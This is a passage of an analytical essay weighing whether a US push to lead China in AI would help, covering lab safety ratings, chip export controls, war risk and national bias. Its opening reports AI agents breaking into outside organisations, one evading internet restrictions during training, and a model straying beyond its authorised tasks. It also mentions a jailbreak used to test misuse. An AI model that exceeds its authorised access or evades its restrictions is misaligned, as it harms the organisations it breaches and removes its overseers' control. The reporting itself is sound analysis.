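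OpenAI's worst incident came in July, when a swarm of its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. It then let outsiders investigate, including the evaluation group METR, which reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. In September an agent got around its internet restrictions during training, and OpenAI announced a much wider pause. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised tasks.

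Anthropic announced on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests dating back to April. It reported a fourth incident in September. It halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, half a year after removing its promise to pause. Meta delayed a model over safety and security concerns, though Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need to slow down.

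Anthropic disclosed its breaches itself, while in OpenAI's case the victim went public first. But OpenAI gave up more training time and a major release. Its incident was also much larger, and by September it faced a Senate inquiry, so it may have given up more simply because it was under more pressure. These pauses all followed accidents or failed tests, so they are weak evidence that either company would stop merely because its next model might be dangerous, particularly if a rival was about to overtake it.

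Amodei and Altman have both promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. If they keep that promise, outsiders will learn about the next incident sooner. But Zvi reads Anthropic's filing as saying that the company won't slow down on its own. He also reads the company's core business plan as using AI to build better AI, a loop it thinks it must close to keep up with its rivals.

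### The latest ratings

For the Future of Life Institute's index, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. They used public documents and the companies' answers to a survey, chose their own weights, and judged each company against fixed standards instead of against one another. The final score is the average of their grades, on a scale where an A is worth 4 and an F is worth 0. The Future of Life Institute gives these results for the five companies in the earlier table:

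| Company | July 2026 | December 2025 | Governance and accountability | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C- | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D | D+ | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F | F |

The small differences between grades mean little. OpenAI missed a C+, which starts at 2.3, by 0.02. In existential safety, the area most relevant to catastrophe, Anthropic and OpenAI got the same poor grade. But the gap between the top three and xAI is large and appears in every area. The reviewers found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team.

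Companies in the same country can also differ more than companies in different countries. The best Chinese company, Z.ai, scored 0.88, well below the three American leaders but above xAI. At least by this measure, an American lead under Anthropic would be very different from one under xAI.

The index rewards openness, since ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing. Mistral, the French company that came last, told AFP that the framework doesn't suit the open models it builds, which anyone can download and modify. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that Mistral, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek never answered the survey. Openness is not the same as carefulness, though outsiders have no reason to assume that a secretive company is careful. The institute, which Tegmark leads, also campaigns for stricter limits on AI. That might lower every company's grades,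 but it doesn't obviously favour one American company over another.

The index uses evidence only up to 3 June, before most of the incidents described above came to light. Its 37 indicators measure how companies handle risk today and cannot show what Amodei, Altman or Musk would do if nobody could stop him, so the index provides more evidence about s than about q.

### Would the differences last?

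Scores can change quickly. The lowest score for a D is 1.0, so xAI's score fell by at least 0.35 points in about seven months, nearly as much as the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI. Some of the drop may come from changes in the panel or the indicators.

Suppose each company's score drifts up or down at random, independently of the others, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points after one year. After t years, the gap between two companies will have changed by an amount with a standard deviation of

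0.3 × √(2t)

Anthropic now leads OpenAI by 0.38, and would have an 81% chance of still being ahead after one year and 66% after five. It leads xAI by 2.01, and would have a 98% chance of still being ahead after five years. The yearly drift behind these estimates is a guess, but at any similar rate the order of the leading companies could easily change, while Anthropic's lead over xAI would be much more likely to last.

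Random drift doesn't change the expected gap between two companies, so it doesn't by itself remove the reason to prefer the one that is better now. But competition may shrink that gap. If every careful company has to copy its least careful rival to survive, we will be able to infer less and less from the companies' records about what each would eventually do.

Great power could also change how leaders behave, and it might widen the differences between them. DeCelles and colleagues found in 2012 that power made people with a weak moral identity more selfish and people with a strong one less selfish. If AI executives respond similarly, judging their characters today would be worthwhile. But the study's subjects were ordinary working adults and students with a little power over others. They hadn't spent years fighting for control of a trillion-dollar company, and they knew they would have to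 live with everyone else afterwards.

Leaders also get replaced. Anyone who chose OpenAI in 2016 because of its board was relying on people who had nearly all left by the end of 2023. Musk and Zuckerberg have stayed in charge of their companies, so it is easier to predict who would control advanced AI if xAI or Meta built it. However, xAI and Meta have the worst ratings of the American companies.

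The evidence therefore gives an engineer a fairly clear comparison between Anthropic and xAI, but a weak one between Anthropic and OpenAI. Joining the more trustworthy company also doesn't guarantee a better future. Suppose an engineer adds one in ten thousand to the chance that the more trustworthy company leads, and that its lead would make the future better by 0.05, counting both safety and values. The expected benefit is 0.000005. If the average future is worth 0.7 once catastrophe is avoided, an added risk of catastrophe of about one in 140,000 would cancel that benefit. An engineer who helps the company build stronger models faster could add that much risk without noticing, while one who works on making the models safe might reduce the risk at either company.

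## Could pushing for one country's lead backfire?

One engineer can add only a little to the risk of catastrophe, but a government trying to keep its country ahead could add much more. This extra risk is c in the analyst's formula, and every value of c so far has been made up. The extra risk could be large, small or negative, depending on how the government's push affects the lead, the speed of both countries' work and the chance of war. It also depends on which country would be more careful, because the push moves control from one to the other.

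### Do chip controls lengthen the lead?

America's main tool is its control over exports of advanced chips. The US used to try to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors. In a September 2022 speech, Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, said it must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips (quoted in ChinaTalk's *New Chip Export Controls Explained*). Less than a month later, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted China's ability to buy or make high-end chips. The official reason was the chips' military use (BIS, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2022), but the same chips train civilian models.

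Chinese laboratories get around the controls by using smuggled chips, renting computing power abroad and training on American models' outputs. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten reports projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, of how much computing power each country would add in 2026. Without smuggling, America would add 31 times as much as China. With smuggling at its usual rate, it would add 10 times as much, and if Nvidia could also sell leading chips to China, about twice as much.

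Until recently, the rules largely didn't cover renting. BIS had advised that a company selling computing power to a customer wasn't exporting anything, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. Under a rule released in November 2026, suppliers need a licence if they know advanced chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will give a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The limit equals roughly 760 of Nvidia's H200 chips. The rule was due to take effect on 19 November, so we can't tell from models already on sale whether it works.

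Washington had meanwhile loosened its controls on the H200, an older chip that can still train large models. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy it. The conditions that followed in January included a limit on shipments to China of half those to American customers, and a 25% tariff as the chips passed through the United States, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* suggests that officials hoped selling China an older chip would slow its efforts to make its own.

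The Chinese government was reluctant to let the chips in. Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026) reports that by May about ten firms had American permission to buy up to 75,000 chips each, but none had arrived, because buyers had pulled back after guidance from Beijing. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* says this was because Beijing wanted firms to use domestic chips and reportedly feared that chips routed through America might contain hidden vulnerabilities. Nvidia did sell China $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips in the quarter that ended in October. But about 600,000 H200s were stuck in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland, and in November Nvidia stopped the shipments without explaining why.

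This episode bears on an early objection to the controls. In 2022, according to CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, critics warned that Chinese customers' money would now go to Chinese chip companies and help them catch up. Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that this is happening, and claims that the gap between the two countries' best models shrank from 12–14 months to two or three while America was tightening the controls. Other recent estimates put the gap at about four to nine months. Even if the gap did shrink, it might have shrunk faster without the controls.

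Graylin's point about domestic chips is harder to dismiss. But China was already spending heavily on its chip industry before 2022, and when America offered to sell it better chips, China mostly turned them down. So China seems to want its own chips whatever America does, though it may want them more because America has cut it off once. Its chip industry is also far behind. Anthropic cites a forecast that Huawei will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. According to Alexander, China itself expects to take ten years to catch up.

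US chip export controls probably lengthen the American lead in AI for now, though nobody knows by how much. They may shorten it in the 2030s if they have sped up the growth of China's chip industry. An analyst who expects lock-in to become possible by 2030 therefore has more reason to support the controls than one who expects it in 2045.

### Time for safety, or a faster race?

Anthropic thinks that tighter controls and better defences against distillation could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. It argues that such a lead would make AI safer because, when Chinese laboratories are close behind, American companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of losing.

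How much of a lead safety measures would use up depends on which measures are adopted. Alexander looks at the bills that American campaigners have proposed, which mostly require the largest companies to publish safety policies, test for catastrophic dangers and tell the government what they find. He estimates that the tests alone would cost a company about $25 million, or 0.1% of a $25 billion training run. People at AI laboratories told him the true cost, including staff time and delay, might be ten times that, or 1%. The next round of rules might add another 1%. America could then train a model 9.8 times as large as China's best instead of 10 times.

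He equates a tenfold advantage in computing power with one to two years. If each further month of lead requires the same percentage increase in computing power, losing 2% of that power shortens the lead by only three to six days. America's current lead is long enough for it to adopt these rules. Some of them might even lengthen the lead, because the security measures that stop an AI from escaping a data centre also make it harder for spies to steal it.

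A longer lead could be valuable, though, if a superintelligence needs many months of testing. A six-month pause would use up most or all of today's lead, but only a quarter to a half of the lead Anthropic hopes for.

But the extra time helps only if the leader uses it for safety. A company that is two years ahead of China may be only weeks ahead of another American company, and it would lose customers to that rival if it paused. Only the government, or an agreement among the companies, could make them all slow down. In November 2026 Trump told other leaders at a summit in Shenzhen that America opposes "anything to control or stifle SI", his term for AI, as The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) reports. A longer lead under such a policy would probably produce stronger models sooner, with little extra time for testing.

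Katzke and Futerman think a race also makes it more likely that people lose control of superintelligence. They argue that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage only if AI's abilities jumped very quickly, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress. But people would also be most likely to lose control during a sudden jump, and a race leaves them less time to prepare. Gradual progress would make a race less dangerous, but it would also make winning less important. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is.

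This is a strong argument against a crash programme to build superintelligence and a weaker one against chip controls. Katzke and Futerman themselves distinguish racing to build superintelligence from keeping a general technological advantage. Chip controls slow Chinese laboratories without directly speeding up American ones, but they could still accelerate the race by convincing the Chinese government that it is in one.

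How China responds to an American push for the lead depends on what China wants. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing no matter what the other does, so an American push changes little. Katzke and Futerman think the countries face a trust dilemma instead, in which each would prefer to hold back if it could be sure the other would too. In that case, an American push gives China a reason to race that it didn't have before.

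China doesn't yet seem to be racing towards superintelligence. Alexander describes its strategy as following closely behind American models while putting slightly weaker ones into factories, robots and drones. He doubts its leaders believe in superintelligence, because if they did, they wouldn't accept being a year or two behind. Graylin also thinks China is concentrating on practical uses while America chases a finish line that doesn't exist. If Alexander and Graylin are right, a very visible American push risks changing Chinese leaders' minds. A quieter one, such as protecting models from theft, is less likely to do so.

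### Which country would be more careful?

American laboratories have a better record on published safety work than Chinese ones, and their models are harder to misuse. Anthropic cites tests by a US government centre in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. Chinese companies also often release models that anyone can download, which lets users remove any safeguards.

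These tests measure how easily criminals could misuse a model, which is a different danger from losing control of a superintelligence. The AI agents that broke into outside systems in 2026 were American. That is weak evidence that American companies are more careless, because America also had the most capable agents and Chinese companies might not have disclosed a similar incident.

Regulation doesn't settle the matter either. Graylin calls China's AI industry one of the most heavily regulated in the world and says the government reviews models before public release. But much of that review concerns political content, so a dangerous model could pass. California and New York have laws aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest developers, but these laws mostly require disclosure and reporting, so they wouldn't stop a determined company.

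The case for Chinese caution rests more on the government's power to order a halt and on Victor Shih's argument that the party would fear an AI it couldn't control. *An AI Race With China Can Be Better Than Not Racing*, a 2024 LessWrong post by the blogger niplav, endorses the related point that if Xi Jinping became convinced AI might destroy humanity, the whole Chinese state could probably act on that belief, whereas the issue would immediately divide the two American parties if a president became convinced of it.

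A weakness in Shih's argument is that a party that fears losing power also has reason to fear an American superintelligence. While that seems remote, the party can be cautious about its own AI. But if America seems about to gain a decisive advantage, the party may decide that building a system it doesn't fully control is less dangerous than letting America win. An American push could therefore make China less careful, which would lower sB.

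Simulation games offer some further evidence. In a game called Intelligence Rising, people play governments and technology companies competing to build transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Companies in the game usually told governments that safety was important and then often neglected it. Elections disrupted American plans, while China was generally "more consistent and rational" in reducing risks. Over the years, the facilitators became more willing to accept China "winning", especially under an agreement that guaranteed Western countries' autonomy.

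This is weak evidence about the real China. It comes from the recollections of three people who ran the games, helped by an interviewer from outside the team. The players were not Chinese or American leaders, and the game deliberately puts them in something like a race. A player representing China may also look consistent partly because that player never faces an election. The games are more useful for exploring how a crisis could unfold than for predicting who would be careful in one.

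America seems to have more careful AI labs, while China may have a government better able to order a halt to development. But we haven't seen either government decide whether to stop a project that might give it global dominance.

### Would a long lead prevent a war or cause one?

A country that is far behind may see no point in fighting, because it expects to lose. Anthropic similarly contrasts a commanding democratic lead with a "destabilizing" neck-and-neck race.

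Katzke and Futerman reach nearly the opposite conclusion about superintelligence. If an American superintelligence could overcome China's nuclear deterrent, China would have a reason to attack before America finished building it, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional missile strikes on data centres and chip factories. Chinese leaders might gamble that America would not use nuclear weapons in response to a limited attack.

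Katzke and Futerman see three ways to avoid this danger. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, America might build it in secret, or China might believe it could still win the race. They think secrecy is probably impossible at the scale needed. A push for a long lead removes the third way, so on their account the danger is greatest when one country is clearly pulling ahead but hasn't yet won.

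The disagreement comes down to whether China's leaders would see AI as a threat to their nuclear deterrent. If they wouldn't, a long lead is unlikely to provoke an attack and might deter one in an ordinary dispute. If they would, the power advantage that makes the lead worth having would also give China a reason to attack, and an attack would become more likely as that advantage grew.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that races in their games often split the players into American and Chinese blocs, with the losing side using military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Running the games made the facilitators much more worried about war. Players also sometimes used force earlier, mostly over Taiwan, which makes most of the world's most advanced chips. Export controls could add to that danger, because the fewer chips China can buy from Taiwan's factories, the less it would lose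 if a war destroyed them.

So far the controls haven't caused anything like this. Trump and Xi met on 19 November 2026, a few days after BIS released its rule on renting. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes a warm meeting, with a trade truce in force until 10 January 2027. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the US Treasury secretary said they had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that he also said America would keep restricting sales of advanced chips. The two governments can therefore cooperate while they argue about chips, but neither has yet had reason to believe that the other's AI was about to make its nuclear weapons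 useless.

A war counts towards c only if it ends in human extinction or loss of control to AI. Even a smaller war could push both countries to deploy untested military AI.

### How much extra risk cancels the gain?

Suppose that America has an 80% chance of controlling advanced AI, and that a push raises this to 85%, so δ is 0.05. Each country has an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe. The future is worth 0.10 under America and 0.06 under China, roughly in line with MacAskill's estimate of 5–10%. Before side effects, the push is worth

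0.05 × (0.8 × 0.10 − 0.8 × 0.06) = 0.0016

To find the extra risk of catastrophe, c, that would cancel this gain of 0.0016, we divide the gain by the average value of a future without catastrophe. After the push, that average is 0.85 × 0.10 + 0.15 × 0.06 = 0.094, so the break-even value of c is 0.0016 / 0.094, or about 1.7 percentage points. The push does harm if it raises the total risk of catastrophe from 20% to more than about 21.7%.

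This threshold would be the same if the futures were worth 1 and 0.6 instead of 0.10 and 0.06, because the gain and the loss would both be ten times as large.

The threshold does depend on how careful each country is:

| sA (America) | sB (China) | Value of the push before side effects | Break-even extra risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.6 | +0.0022 | 2.3 points |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | +0.0016 | 1.7 points |
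| 0.7 | 0.9 | +0.0008 | 0.9 points |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | −0.0002 | none |

In the last row, the push does harm even if it doesn't affect the race, because China's greater caution outweighs the better future expected if America leads. The push would have to reduce the risk by about 0.2 points to do no net harm.

That row requires a very large difference in caution. With these values for the two futures, China is the better controller only if America's chance of avoiding catastrophe is less than 60% of China's. The evidence on laboratories and governments doesn't come close to showing a gap that large. Someone could still believe there is one if they were confident that Beijing, but not Washington, would stop a dangerous project.

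Pushing for one country's lead is more likely to backfire through its effect on the race. Suppose one reasonable person thinks a longer American lead would allow time for safety work and cut the risk of catastrophe by two percentage points, while another thinks it would make both countries hurry and raise the risk by three. If both countries start at 80%, the push is worth about +0.0035 on the first estimate and −0.0012 on the second. None of the evidence above lets us choose between estimates only five points apart.

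### A model of racing and giving up

niplav's post goes further than a single set of numbers. It uses a Monte Carlo model, which draws each uncertain quantity at random from a range many times and looks at the spread of results. The model compares an America that races China with one that gives up and leaves China to build transformative AI alone. Catastrophe is worth 0, and a future built by a careful international project is worth 1 on average. These are the post's average inputs, with the last column multiplying the chance of avoiding catastrophe by the value of the future:

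| Outcome | Chance of catastrophe | Value of the future if avoided | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| America wins a race | 10% | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| China wins a race | 20% | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| China builds it without a race | 15% | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| A joint international project builds it | 2% | 1.00 | 0.98 |

Racing came out better than giving up, which surprised the author. Under the post's dates for when each country would succeed, America wins about 53% of the races, so racing has an average value of about 0.75, compared with 0.72 for giving up.

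The post also considers America giving up racing and trying to persuade China to join an international project. It concludes that this beats racing if the chance of success is at least 20%, but it tested only 10%, which was too low, and 20%, which was enough. On the average inputs, the two options are equally good when the chance is about 12%.

A commenter pointed out that the model wrongly draws the two countries' dates for transformative AI independently, as if it could be easy to build in one country and hard in the other. If China is about a year behind, America should win far more often than it does in the model. If America wins 90% of the time, a race is worth about 0.83, and persuading China would need a 43% chance of success to be better.

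The result depends even more on how dangerous a race is. If America wins 53% of the time, giving up becomes better once the risk of catastrophe under a racing America exceeds about 16%. If America wins 90% of the time, the threshold is about 23%. The model uses 10% for this risk, but its author puts it at about 55%. If it is 55%, and China working alone would face a risk of 45%, then racing is worth at most 0.43, even if America is certain to win, and giving up is worth 0.47.

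Other commenters objected that the model leaves out how each country's choice affects the other's. The model also assumes that most of the risk comes from how hard AI is to control, and that human effort can't do much about this. One reader replied that this assumes the conclusion, because the main worry about a race is that the developers who put the least effort into safety will win it.

The analyst's question is narrower than niplav's, because America will compete with or without her policy. If the policy raises America's chance of control from 80% to 85%, and the first two rows of the table are right, it is worth about +0.011. An extra 1.2 percentage points of risk would cancel that gain. The post assumes that racing raises China's risk by five points, from 15% to 20%. If the policy raised the risk by a quarter of that amount, whoever won, it would do more harm than good.

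## How much do national and group loyalties shape these judgments?

Whether the analyst judges her policy to be good or bad can depend on estimates that differ by only a few percentage points, so even a modest bias towards her own country could change her judgment. In 2025 someone asked other effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good) whether the common belief that America should develop AGI before China rests on evidence or only on patriotism.

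The questioner imagined trying to persuade an open-minded Chinese citizen, who might answer that her village once had no electricity and that she is now a software engineer. In her view, the Chinese government has done more for its people over the past thirty years than the American government has for Americans. She might expect China to look after workers who lose their jobs to AI. She might also point out that America grew by using better technology to destroy native societies, which is much like what people now fear from AI.

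Some replies disputed her points, pointing out, for instance, that China's growth started from the poverty Mao left behind and that Taiwan and South Korea grew very fast too. When others listed China's abuses, an Indonesian answered with the massacre of at least 500,000 of his compatriots in the 1960s under a general whom the US supported. Most of the facts on both sides are right, but people disagree about which of them predict how a government would use superintelligence, and loyalty can easily affect their answers.

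### Experiments on rivals and groups

People tend to think less of a proposal when a rival makes it, which psychologists call reactive devaluation. In the 1980s Lee Ross, Constance Stillinger and colleagues asked American pedestrians about a plan for the US and the Soviet Union to make drastic cuts to their nuclear weapons. When told that the plan came from President Reagan, 90% thought it would favour America or treat both sides equally. The figure was 80% when the plan was credited to unnamed policy analysts, and 44% when it was credited to Mikhail Gorbachev. Gorbachev's name therefore lowered the figure by more than Reagan's raised it, although at 80% it had little room to rise.

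Some of this distrust may have been reasonable. Gorbachev knew far more about Soviet weapons than any pedestrian, so his support for the plan was a reason to suspect it suited him.

Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002), in *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*, changed the stated author of real peace plans. Israeli Jews rated an Israeli plan lower when they thought Palestinians had written it. Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs each rated a Palestinian plan lower when they thought it came from the other side. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Peace in the Middle East May Be Impossible*, Ross said that Israelis preferred the Palestinian plan labelled as Israeli to the Israeli plan labelled as Palestinian.

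Political loyalties also played a part. Jewish hawks, but not Jewish doves, thought that a proposal from Israel's own dovish government was relatively bad for their people and good for their adversaries. An American's opinion of a U.S. push for the lead in AI might also depend on which party is in power.

People also favour groups that mean almost nothing to them. Around 1970, Henri Tajfel and colleagues told schoolboys in Bristol that they were being grouped by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or Kandinsky, but assigned the groups at random. The boys then divided small sums of money among other boys, knowing only which group each belonged to. They tended to favour their own group, and often gave it less than they could have in order to widen its lead over the other. One set of choices ranged from 19 points for their own group and 25 for the other to 7 for their own and 1 for the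 other.

Favouritism towards one's own group is usually modest. In 2014 Daniel Balliet and colleagues combined 212 results from experiments on cooperation and found that people favoured their own group by about a third of a standard deviation.

A 1988 experiment by Myron Rothbart and William Hallmark bears more directly on export controls. Participants took the side of one of two invented countries, and tended to think that coercion would work better on the other country and conciliation better on their own. Americans who make this mistake might expect chip controls to discourage China, even though they'd expect similar treatment to make America more determined. *Hawkish Biases* lists the related error of provoking hostility by ignoring how one's actions look to others. Errors like these would lead the analyst to underestimate c, the extra risk of catastrophe from the push, and to overrate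 her own country.

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 seems to test how nationality affects people's views about who should lead in AI, although a thorough search might find one. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) reports a related survey from January 2026, in which Ipsos asked 1,000 people in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Taiwan, about military AI and their trust in major powers. The survey doesn't show how much patriotism shifts people's estimates of qA and qB.

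### Who gains from the race story?

People can also favour an American lead because they profit from it. The day after attending Trump's inauguration in 2025, Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, published a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that America must win the "AI War". Transformer reports that Scale had won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. In 2017 Sam Altman reportedly told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

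Mark Zuckerberg's changing stance on China suggests self-interest more than national loyalty. In 2016 he jogged around Tiananmen Square while trying to win over the Chinese government. Two years later, when senators questioned him after a scandal over Facebook users' data, he warned that restricting American companies would let Chinese competitors get ahead.

Government departments can gain too. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, told Transformer it was an open secret in Washington that attaching the word "China" to a proposal gets it done.

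Officials give other reasons. Important people in the Biden administration believed that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. Several of Trump's officials and advisers don't think AGI is near, and one, Sriram Krishnan, called the idea a harmful distraction. David Sacks, while he was Trump's AI adviser, said winning meant the world running on American technology instead of China's. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the real threat to AI safety was letting any other country set the global standard.

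The goal of beating China survived even though many of the people in charge no longer accepted the main reason for it. There may be other good reasons for the goal, but we'd also expect it to survive if people had chosen it first and found reasons for it later.

Companies also use the race to argue for opposite policies, each of which suits the company recommending it. Anthropic wants tighter chip controls so that America wins, while Nvidia says America wins by selling its technology to the world.

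Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) reports that most of the talk about beating China comes from the AI industry, but it also quotes the industry's reasons. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said the winner would build the AI "rails" the rest of the world uses. Amodei objected that DeepSeek answers to an authoritarian government that has violated human rights. Lehane's reason is mostly commercial, while Amodei's would be just as good coming from someone with no financial stake in AI.

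People who criticise the race story can have interests too. Transformer's article discloses that its main funder, Coefficient Giving, used to be called Open Philanthropy. Under that name it funded research groups that helped shape Biden's policy, and the article criticises the thinking behind that policy. The criticism is slightly more credible because it doesn't obviously please the funder.

### Does bias make the belief worthless?

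A debunking argument tries to undermine a belief by explaining why people hold it. If an analyst would favour an American lead whether or not it made the future better, then her support is no evidence that such a lead would make the future better.

Suppose, as an invented example, that someone starts with even odds that an American lead is better. If it is better, 90% of American analysts would favour it, and if it isn't, 80% still would. Learning that one of them favours it raises the chance that it is better only to 53%. If both figures were 90%, the chance would stay at 50%. An American analyst who opposes the lead provides stronger evidence, lowering the chance to 33%. Agreement among many American analysts adds less evidence than it would if their judgments were independent, because the same loyalty may have misled them all.

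But the argument applies only to the analyst's opinion, and she can also give reasons. If she says that Chinese courts can't overrule the party, anyone can check whether she's right, regardless of her patriotism. Her belief would be worthless only if loyalty were her only reason for it.

Loyalty also affects how much weight she gives to each fact, which is harder to correct for. When the evidence allows a range of numbers, she can choose the end that suits her country every time. Each number would be reasonable, but her total could be far too favourable to America.

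An equally able analyst in Beijing may do the same for China. Suppose the American thinks the American future is better by 0.3, while the Chinese analyst thinks the Chinese future is better by 0.1. If both have shifted their estimates towards their own country by the same amount, the American future is really better by 0.1. The policy is then worth +0.0016 instead of +0.0048, and the extra risk of catastrophe that would cancel the benefit falls from 0.56 percentage points to about 0.17. America's advantage disappears only if the American's bias is three times as large as the Chinese analyst's.

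People who know they may be biased can also overcorrect. The British socialists Sidney and Beatrice Webb were deeply disappointed with capitalism at home. They visited the Soviet Union in 1932 and published an admiring book about it in 1935, although millions of people there had starved to death in the meantime. An American ashamed of his own government may similarly excuse actions by the CCP that he would never excuse at home.

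Similar mistakes can affect an engineer's view of her employer. Someone who has spent years at Anthropic has friends there and probably owns shares, so her belief that it is the most careful company is weak evidence that it is. An engineer who left after a quarrel may be biased against it.

### Outsiders, emigrants and people who changed sides

People from other countries might be better judges if they are loyal to neither America nor China. In 2025 the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. The median share who trusted the United States was 37%, compared with 27% for China and 53% for the European Union. This slightly favours America over China, but most of the countries were American allies and Pew didn't survey China. The question was also about regulation today rather than the long-run future.

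People from other countries have their own histories with America and China. The Indonesian in the 2025 discussion judged America by what it had done to his country, and someone from Vietnam might remember wars with both. An Australian wrote that the thought of either country ruling forever terrified him so much that he would rather risk an AI nobody controlled. If people from countries with very different histories agreed, no single loyalty could easily explain it, but they could still all be wrong about the far future.

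Emigrants know things that outsiders don't, such as what happens to someone who complains to an official. Far more people have moved from China to the United States than the other way, which is evidence of where people expect to live better. But higher wages explain much of this movement, and a pleasant country to live in might still use superintelligence badly. Emigrants also differ from the people who stayed. Those who fled government persecution know the most about it, while people who prospered at home may never have had a reason to leave.

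People who changed sides gave up friends and safety, so we can usually rule out simple loyalty to their old side as the reason for what they say. Viktor Kravchenko, a Soviet official who defected in 1944, accurately described famine and labour camps that many Western admirers of Stalin refused to believe in. But defectors may also want revenge or need to please their hosts. An Iraqi refugee in Germany, whom intelligence agencies called Curveball, falsely claimed that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. The United States used his story to help justify invading Iraq in 2003, and he later admitted he had lied to bring down Saddam Hussein.

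The identity of emigrants and defectors can also make them more persuasive than their evidence deserves. Research on Jewish Israelis suggests that human rights criticism of Israel is more effective when it comes from other Israelis than from Americans, including Jewish Americans. An audience might believe Curveball for the same reason it believes Kravchenko. It's safer to trust emigrants and defectors on things they saw themselves and others can confirm, and to give much less weight to their forecasts.

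### Checks the analyst could use

The analyst can check her judgment by swapping the countries. She could imagine reading that a Chinese company's agents, not OpenAI's, had broken into Hugging Face, and that Xi, not Trump, had then put his intelligence chief in charge of keeping his country ahead in AI. If this would have alarmed her more than the real events did, she should try to explain why. She may have a good reason, such as that outside investigators could examine what OpenAI's agents did. If she has none, she has probably been judging the country rather than the event.

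Swapping the countries can also expose a bias against America. Someone who plays down the camps in Xinjiang should ask what they would say if the US government had locked up a million members of a minority.

Naming the people who would be in charge also helps. In another online discussion, a Norwegian objected to talk of beating "China", where he has friends, although he would much rather see Altman or Musk control AGI than Xi Jinping. If the analyst writes "Xi" or "the Politburo" instead of "China", she has to say what she expects those people to do and name the Americans she is comparing them with.

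Next, she can write down what would change her mind. She might decide to halve her estimate of America's advantage if a president ignored a Supreme Court ruling, and to raise her estimate of China's future if Beijing let independent experts inspect its laboratories and publish what they found. Deciding in advance makes it harder to explain the event away later. If she can't think of any realistic event that would change her mind, her belief probably doesn't depend much on evidence.

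Predictions provide a stricter test, because events can prove them wrong. The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 political experts over about two decades. On average they did little better than chance, and those who explained everything with one big idea did worse than the rest. The analyst could write down the chance that, by a certain date, each government will stop a dangerous AI project, jail a prominent critic or publish the results of safety tests. The outcomes would show whether she consistently expects too much of one country, though not what either government would do with absolute power.

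Suppose she considers twenty possible good decisions by each government, and gives the American ones a 70% chance on average and the Chinese ones 30%. If twelve of the American decisions and eight of the Chinese ones happen, the actual difference between the two rates is 20 percentage points, half of what she expected. With only forty predictions, an error of that size could easily be due to chance, so she'd need many more. If the analyst in Beijing answered the same questions, comparing their records would also show roughly which of them needs the larger correction.

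## Can the sign be known when so much is unforeseen?

Even an analyst with no national bias and an excellent forecasting record could weigh only the considerations she had thought of. A donor to OpenAI in 2016 might have considered a faster AI race, but not the effects of Anthropic, which didn't exist yet. This is an example of unawareness, which means having thought of some important possibilities only roughly or not at all. In a series of forum posts in 2025, DiGiovanni argued that because of unawareness, caring equally about everyone's welfare, wherever and whenever they live, gives us no reason to prefer any action to any other.

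*Cluelessness*, his 2026 summary, gives the argument three premises:

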